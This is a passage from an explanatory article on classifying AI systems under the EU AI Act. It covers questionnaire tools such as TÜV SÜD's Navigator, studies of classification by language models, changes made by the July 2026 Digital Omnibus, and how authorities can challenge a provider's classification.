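Definitions and worked examples were the most popular forms of help, while references to the legal text were the least effective. This is a reason to be cautious about the Navigator's legal references, which TÜV SÜD presents as one of the tool's strengths. A lawyer can use them to check the questions, but a product manager probably gains more from an example. Only six of the 67 users opened the contact details for an expert, yet survey respondents gave this option the highest score. Apparently, most users did not need an expert, and those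 who did valued one highly.

All the participants worked for the same company, and the researchers sometimes explained a question to the observed group. The data were also collected before the European Commission published its guidelines on the definition of AI in February 2025, so users now have more official examples to work from.

An earlier study, *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif et al., 2024), tested whether people without legal training could classify AI systems correctly with a decision tree. Schnitzer and colleagues regard it as early evidence that self-service classification is feasible. But the study used a draft of the Act, so its results do not apply directly to the law now in force.

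### Can software do it instead?

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of 628 German AI startups, is the largest attempt to automate classification under the final Act. A language model with web search collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the startups' public materials. Five language models then voted on the category of each use, and two people reviewed the results. The institute assigned each startup the category of its riskiest use.

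The reviewers could not classify 69 of the startups, either because the public information was incomplete or because the category depended on how customers would use the product. Of the remaining 559, about a quarter were high-risk, another quarter had transparency duties and nearly half were low-risk. None was prohibited. The high-risk share is above the 5% to 15% of AI applications that the Commission expected in 2021, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The institute counted companies by their riskiest product and did not apply the exceptions in Article 6(3), which would have moved some companies out of the high-risk category.

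The models' labels matched the reviewers' final decisions for 89.6% of the startups. This probably overstates their accuracy, because the reviewers saw the models' answers before deciding and the figure excludes the 69 unclear cases. The models erred mostly on the side of caution, labelling 49 low-risk startups as high-risk but never placing a high-risk startup in a lower category. By the reviewers' count, more than a quarter of the startups labelled high-risk were not high-risk.

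Missing context was the main obstacle. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but can easily become high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. Software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that classification still needs people with both legal and technical expertise, and warns against over-simplified checklists.

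A company filling in the Navigator knows its own product better than the institute does and can ask its engineers. This does not help much if the product has many uses. A company that sells battery analysis software to both toy makers and grid operators would be wise to complete the questionnaire once for each use.

A smaller experiment tested how well a language model separates the four risk categories. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, gave a mid-sized model the relevant articles of the Act and asked it to classify 339 short descriptions of AI systems. They scored it with three measures:

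- **Precision** is the share of the systems placed in a category that really belong there.
- **Recall** is the share of the systems in a category that the model found.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A perfect score is 1, and a low value for either measure pulls F1 down.

| Measure | Prohibited | High-risk | Limited risk | Minimal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
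| Precision | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The model did well on the two strictest categories but recognised fewer than three in ten of the minimal-risk systems. Most of its errors were minimal-risk systems labelled "limited risk", so only about half of its limited-risk labels were right.

These scores are weak evidence about real products. Another language model wrote the descriptions, following instructions to produce examples of each category, and the researchers say that lawyers still need to validate the data. They present the test more as a demonstration of the dataset than as an evaluation.

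The researchers' definitions also account for part of the confusion between the two lower categories. They based limited risk on Article 50 and Article 10, but Article 10 sets data quality requirements for high-risk systems. The law draws a clearer line, because Article 50 lists the situations that create transparency duties. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) leave limited risk out of their scheme because they do not consider it a distinct level of risk. A company can avoid the problem by ignoring the label and checking the duties in Article 50 one by one.

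Newer models have since surpassed those used in both experiments. A stronger model would probably interpret the law better, but it could not supply facts missing from a product description.

### How a correct result goes out of date

A correct classification can become wrong if the law, the product or its use changes. The Digital Omnibus on AI made many earlier results wrong in July 2026.

One change concerns the term that had confused Schnitzer and colleagues' participants. The AI Act already treated a component as a safety component if it fulfilled a "safety function" or if its failure would endanger people or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was. The European Union concluded that this left providers unsure and could make too many systems high-risk. Under the amended definition, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce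 risks to health and safety. AI that only optimises performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would be dangerous.

Suppose a manufacturer adds AI to an industrial machine to save electricity by adjusting the motor speed, and the machine needs an outside assessment. The Omnibus changes the answers as follows:

| Question | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
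| Is the AI a safety component? | Unclear | No, if it only optimises performance |
| Which section of Annex I covers machinery? | Section A | Section B |
| Result for the optimiser | Possibly high-risk | Not high-risk under Annex I |
| Result if a fault could injure someone | High-risk, under the AI Act's own requirements | High-risk, with requirements to follow in machinery law |

A cautious user of an old questionnaire could still get "high-risk" for the harmless version. For the dangerous version, the old questionnaire would give the right category but the wrong set of rules. The Commission has to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. For both versions, the manufacturer also has to check Annex III, for instance because the software might measure how fast individual workers operate the machine.

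Specialists can miss such changes too. In a footnote on the provisional agreement of May 2026, appliedAI Institute for Europe wrote that the Omnibus would adjust deadlines and leave the classification rules unchanged. The adopted text changes both, so the institute may need to recheck some of its high-risk results.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. An ordinary image generator might have been correctly classified as "limited risk" in 2025, but marketing it can now be illegal if it lacks adequate safeguards. Its classification therefore depends partly on the quality of the provider's filters.

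Participants in the questionnaire study made mistakes because they thought about how others might abuse their systems. Under the new prohibitions, however, providers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A help text that tells users to think only of the intended purpose would prevent the earlier mistakes but lead users to overlook this misuse.

A company can also make its own classification out of date by changing how it uses a system. If it buys a general chatbot and starts using it to rank job applicants, it can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original provider normally has to hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the company may have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

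A provider's duties also depend on the date of the first sale. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the high-risk rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A questionnaire that doesn't cover the date of the first sale can therefore lead a provider to the wrong duties even if it classifies the system correctly.

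TÜV SÜD announced its version of the Navigator ten months before the Omnibus took effect, so users can't tell from the announcement whether the questions now reflect the amendments. They can check the questionnaire itself, which, if updated, should treat machinery as a Section B product and include AI that generates non-consensual intimate images in its list of prohibited practices.

The official examples may change too. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems seven weeks before the EU signed the Omnibus into law, and says it may update the examples over time. In September 2026 the Commission still described the guidelines on its help site as a draft awaiting formal adoption. A company that relies on one of the examples should first check for a final version, especially if the example involves a safety component.

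The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines even though they are not binding. A close match with an official example therefore supports a classification better than any questionnaire result.

### What if an authority disagrees?

No authority has to accept the result of a questionnaire, even an official one. The provider remains responsible for its classification even if it answered every question honestly and the tool's result was wrong.

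The law is most explicit about providers that rely on one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3). The Omnibus kept their documentation and registration duties but shortened the registration form, which no longer includes a summary of the reasons. The full reasoning must now be in the provider's own file, which national authorities can request.

A saved "not high-risk" result would be a poor substitute for that file. For the CV converter described earlier, the provider would need to record that the software attaches no weight to the content, does not profile applicants and is not part of a package that ranks them. The questionnaire can help structure this record, but the provider has to supply the facts.

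Under Article 80 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority that doubts that such an exception applies can evaluate the system itself. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules also faces a fine. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that misclassification can lead to penalties. A dated record of honest answers could help a provider show that its mistake was not deliberate, but it would still have to bring the system into compliance.

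The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole authority responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to the system and have a product withdrawn from the market. Sending the office incorrect information risks a separate fine, so a company should verify a questionnaire result before using it in a reply.

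Several member states had still not appointed all the necessary authorities when the Omnibus was published, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company in one of these countries may hear no objection to its classification simply because nobody is able to check it yet.

Providers also have a motive to choose a lower category, since it brings fewer duties. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies exploit their freedom over how to measure risk and end up classifying their systems too low. With a free questionnaire, a user who dislikes the result can simply go back and change an answer. An authority could discover this by asking for the reasoning, but not from the questionnaire alone.

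Authorities are less likely to discover the opposite mistake, because they have little reason to investigate a company that does more than the law requires. The mistake can still be expensive. appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year on compliance for a single high-risk product. A small company that gets an unexpected "high-risk" result therefore has good reason to pay for a legal opinion before it starts work on the requirements.
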